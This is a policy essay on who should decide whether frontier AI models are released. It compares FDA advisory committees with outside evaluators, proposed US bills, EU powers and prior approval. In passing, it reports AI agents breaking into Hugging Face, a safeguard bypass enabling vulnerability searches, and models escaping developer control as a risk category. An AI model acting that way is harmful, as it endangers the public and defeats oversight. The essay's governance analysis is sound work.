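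The argument also assumes that the advice causes the agreement. The FDA may agree with its committees mainly because its own scientists read the same trials and also want to protect patients. In that case, a developer could copy the advisory system exactly and get much less agreement, because its decision-makers would lack the FDA's scientific staff and its aim of protecting patients.

### What pushes developers to listen

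Developers face pressures that the FDA doesn't. Business customers can switch to another company's model if they think a developer is careless. A written warning would be damaging evidence in a lawsuit. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and some are willing to speak out. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) mentions employees warning of disaster after a summer of incidents involving AI agents.

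The government can also intervene without a special AI law. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30. The risk of another such suspension gives developers a commercial reason to take an evaluator's security warnings seriously.

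These pressures are strongest when the harm would be visible, traceable to one company and small enough for that company to pay for. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little pressure once the possible harm exceeds that amount. Customers may not notice a risk that falls on other people. Competition can also discourage developers from waiting, because they may lose business to those that don't.

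The FDA's record is therefore weak support for leaving AI developers to weigh outside advice themselves. Because the FDA is a public agency that takes non-binding advice, its record better supports giving release decisions to a similar agency.

### How a follow rate of 95 percent can mean nothing

Even a high follow rate for AI developers could be falsely reassuring. Suppose evaluators assess 100 models, find 95 acceptable and warn against five. Compare two developers that each receive this advice:

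| | Acceptable models released | Warnings heeded | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 95% |
| Second developer | 90 of 95 | 5 of 5 | 95% |

The first developer releases every model and would have done so without evaluators. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0. The second developer holds back every model that evaluators warned about, as well as five they had no objection to, and its kappa is 0.64.

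The follow rate treats the two kinds of disagreement as equal, but their costs can be very different. The second developer loses the benefits of five acceptable models, at least for a while. If each of the five models with warnings has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, the first developer's chance of causing at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent

Averaging good and bad decisions together makes some sense when people can repair the harm. If the harm is irreversible, 95 correct releases do not make up for one disaster, so the relevant measure is the share of warnings that the developer heeds.

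The share of warnings a developer heeds is hard to learn from experience. If a developer heeded all of its first five warnings, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for that share would still run from 48 to 100 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a developer heeds at least 95 percent of warnings, we would need to see it heed 59 in a row. At five warnings per 100 assessments, that would take about 1,180 assessments.

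The FDA's response to its advisory committees' warnings would also be less reassuring in AI. By November 2022, the agency had approved a third of the new drugs whose latest committee vote was negative, often after new evidence arrived. Harm from a drug usually builds up patient by patient, and the agency can add a warning or withdraw the product. An AI developer can also switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, or undo an attack that someone has carried out with it.

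Since a reassuring record would take so long to build, several people have proposed rules that would give warnings more force from the start.

### Publishing the advice and requiring an answer

Publishing recommendations is the least intrusive option, and it would let outsiders compare the advice with what the developer did. The record could also be useful later. *FDA for AI* (2024), an AI Now Institute memo from a group of experts on drugs and AI, argued that record-keeping would provide "legal hooks" for enforcement after something went wrong. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Illinois's legislature has passed a bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits of frontier developers.

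The main federal proposal would go further and require an answer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would make the largest developers hire an outside evaluator with a licence from the Commerce Department. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would need one. The process would work like this:

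1. At least every six months, the evaluator sends a report to the developer and Commerce at the same time. The report lists weaknesses and recommends corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the evaluator in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer sends Commerce a summary of the findings with the evaluator's opinion. It must also publish the report, with redactions and a justification for them.

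The signed opinion would fill a gap in the current AI record by requiring evaluators to reach a verdict on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to what FDA committees consider. But the bill does not expressly require the developer to publish its answer or the evaluator's opinion of that answer. Commerce could calculate how often developers followed the recommendations, but the public would see only the recommendations.

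A developer could also respond on time and refuse the recommendations. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to submit the required documents, but it does not list refusing a recommendation as a violation. Commerce could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. Without such rules, the duty to respond would resemble the one in American clean air law, except that the developer would have to describe its actions but not justify a refusal. Because the reports follow a set schedule, a company could also release several models between one report and the next, although the evaluator would have to send a supplementary report within seven days of finding that an earlier conclusion no longer held.

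Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensing evaluators is better than writing detailed technical standards into law, because good practice will change. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, wants licensed evaluators to compete and improve their methods, and wants the government to be able to revoke the licences of those whose work is poor. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed the plan in September.

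The developer would still choose and pay its evaluator, so a lenient one might attract more business. The bill tries to counter this by putting an evaluator's licence at risk if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer failed to make. This gives evaluators a good reason to report weaknesses, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by recommending every correction they can think of. A developer that gets 200 recommendations could then adopt most of them while ignoring the important ones.

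### Pausing a release after negative advice

A stronger rule would automatically delay a release when an evaluator advised against it. The delay would give the developer time to fix the model and the government time to decide whether to act. Drug law has a similar delay at an earlier stage. A company must normally wait 30 days after applying to the FDA before it begins testing a new drug in people, and the FDA can object during that time.

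Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft bill includes an automatic pause. The closest provision in each requires evaluators to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours about an imminent catastrophic risk.

The main drawback would be false alarms. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous, and evaluators catch four of them but also object to ten of the 95 safe ones. There would be 14 pauses, and ten of them would delay a safe model. If pausing a dangerous model always led to a fix, the rule would be worthwhile as long as releasing a dangerous model did more than 3.5 times as much harm as a pause (14 pauses divided by four dangerous models caught). A catastrophe would easily do that much more harm than a month's delay to a commercial product, but a minor security flaw probably would not, so a sensible rule would apply only to severe risks.

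A pause would also change what evaluators say. An evaluator that depends on developers for work might avoid words that trigger a delay, and a developer might share less with an evaluator that could delay its product. Both problems would be smaller if someone other than the developer assigned the evaluator and the law guaranteed evaluators access.

### Letting the government block a model

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026) noted in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page draft never names the company. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then confirmed that the draft put the company's proposals into legislative language.

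The draft and the FRONTIER Act have similar thresholds for blocking a model. The main difference is who makes the decision.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce asks | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Harm at stake | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| First suspension | 45 days | Up to 45 days |
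| Who can be an evaluator | Organisations that register and certify themselves | Organisations that Commerce licenses |
| Regular assessments | Every 180 days | At least every six months |

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft would require the risk to be foreseeable and imminent, and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. An evaluator's warning could therefore start the process but would carry no special weight in court.

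Hashim judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but better on company security, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research. The draft would make the court consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it would not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expected that without licensing requirements, evaluators would compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

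Cimino defended the court's role. He wrote that halting a model is a substantial power and the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that some AI mistakes are irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

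Mowshowitz has the better argument when the danger is both imminent and irreversible. If a court takes a week to decide, a dangerous model may stay in use for that week, whereas if the Secretary acts first and is wrong, customers lose the model until someone corrects the mistake. The FRONTIER Act also protects developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the company could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. A longer order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. If a court could issue an emergency order within hours, before hearing the developer, the bills would differ much less.

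Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft bill is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills would override some state rules on frontier AI. That would be harmful if the federal system proved weak, especially under Anthropic's draft, which would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators. Anthropic has promised to rewrite its override provision, which Cimino called "not precise enough". Other House members proposed a separate "kill switch" bill in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

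Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission's direct powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and allow it to evaluate the models before release. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

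The Commission may have too few people to use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the Chinese news outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The power to block a model is of little use against dangers officials don't know about, so outside evaluators could help if they had to report serious risks to the Commission as well as to the developer.

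### Requiring approval before release

Under full prior approval, a developer could not release a model until a regulator agreed. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* supports this, arguing that AI companies have already broken voluntary commitments. It quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, who said we "cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies". The institute had earlier studied FDA-style oversight of large AI models in *Safe before sale* (2023).

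Under prior approval, a company has to produce evidence that its model is safe before it can sell it, whereas officials who want to block a model that is already available have to find evidence that it is dangerous. Drug companies pay for large trials because the FDA won't approve their products without them. An agency also can't decide how much risk is acceptable without knowing what people gain in return. The AI Now Institute says regulators should judge safety and effectiveness together, and that AI policy has concentrated on risk while neglecting whether the systems work.

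The FDA model fits AI poorly in several respects. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that a simple version would suit frontier models badly, because the product that needs approval is hard to define, many of the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and several organisations may be involved in building and using a model. Defining the product was already a problem with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released a later version than the one Apollo had advised against, and the system card includes no second assessment by Apollo. A regulator would have to decide which updates need fresh approval. Requiring it for every update may delay safety fixes, but requiring it for only a few could let a developer make a large change to a model after approval.

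Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with milder regulation could overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their work, is more favourable to approval but also calls for preparation first. It makes three urgent recommendations and four more that governments should seriously pursue before they apply the system to frontier models.

An AI regulator with the power to approve releases would probably still consult outside experts and keep the final decision, as the FDA does. It might then overrule them under pressure from a popular company, or stop consulting them after an unwelcome answer. Officials may also become too cautious, because the public would blame them if a model they approved caused a disaster, but might never notice the benefits lost by delaying one.

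### The case for leaving the decision with developers

Developers can act faster than any of these procedures. They may find a flaw and change the model the same day, while the median wait for FDA approval after a favourable vote was 75 days. Delay can also be dangerous if the new model is safer than the one people are using. This is a good reason to let developers make repairs without permission, but a rule could allow quick repairs and still require a pause before releasing a much more capable model.

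Developers also know their models best. They have the training records, the internal test results and the engineers who built the system, while the Commission has 36 people for the whole industry. But this knowledge is a weaker reason to leave developers in charge of severe risks to outsiders, because the developer gets most of the benefit and others would suffer most of the harm.

The tests are immature as well. Apollo, for example, could not give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in the time it had. A regulator that relied on such tests might block safe models and approve dangerous ones, but the developer has to rely on them too. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, that is as much a reason to delay the release as to trust the developer.

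Candour is harder to protect, because employees may tell an evaluator in private about a weakness that they would never put in a document for regulators and reporters. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators a right of access to records, systems and staff, but a law cannot make engineers volunteer their doubts. Trial monitoring committees manage a similar problem by meeting in closed session and giving the sponsor a short recommendation. AI evaluators could likewise keep their discussions private and publish only their recommendations and the developer's answers.

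Political control is the most serious objection to giving the government more power, and the block on Fable 5 shows why. The order cited national security but came with little documentation, according to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026). The trigger was a way around the model's safeguards that let users search software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competitors' models had it too. When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. An official could use the same power to punish a company for its politics or to demand changes unrelated to safety.

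But the government used that power without any of the proposed laws, so leaving release decisions with developers does not prevent political control. A statute with defined harms, written findings, deadlines and appeals could make abuse harder if officials could not bypass it. The FRONTIER Act would be the only route for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Cimino said Anthropic's draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, so an official who expected to lose in court could still try those powers instead.

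Two objections to government control, that officials are slow and that tests are unreliable, are serious for a system that requires approval before any model is released. They matter much less for a rule that requires a developer to publish an evaluator's recommendation and its own response, since the developer could still release the model the same day. But the developer could ignore every warning, so the rule could not replace a power to block a model when the harm would be irreversible.
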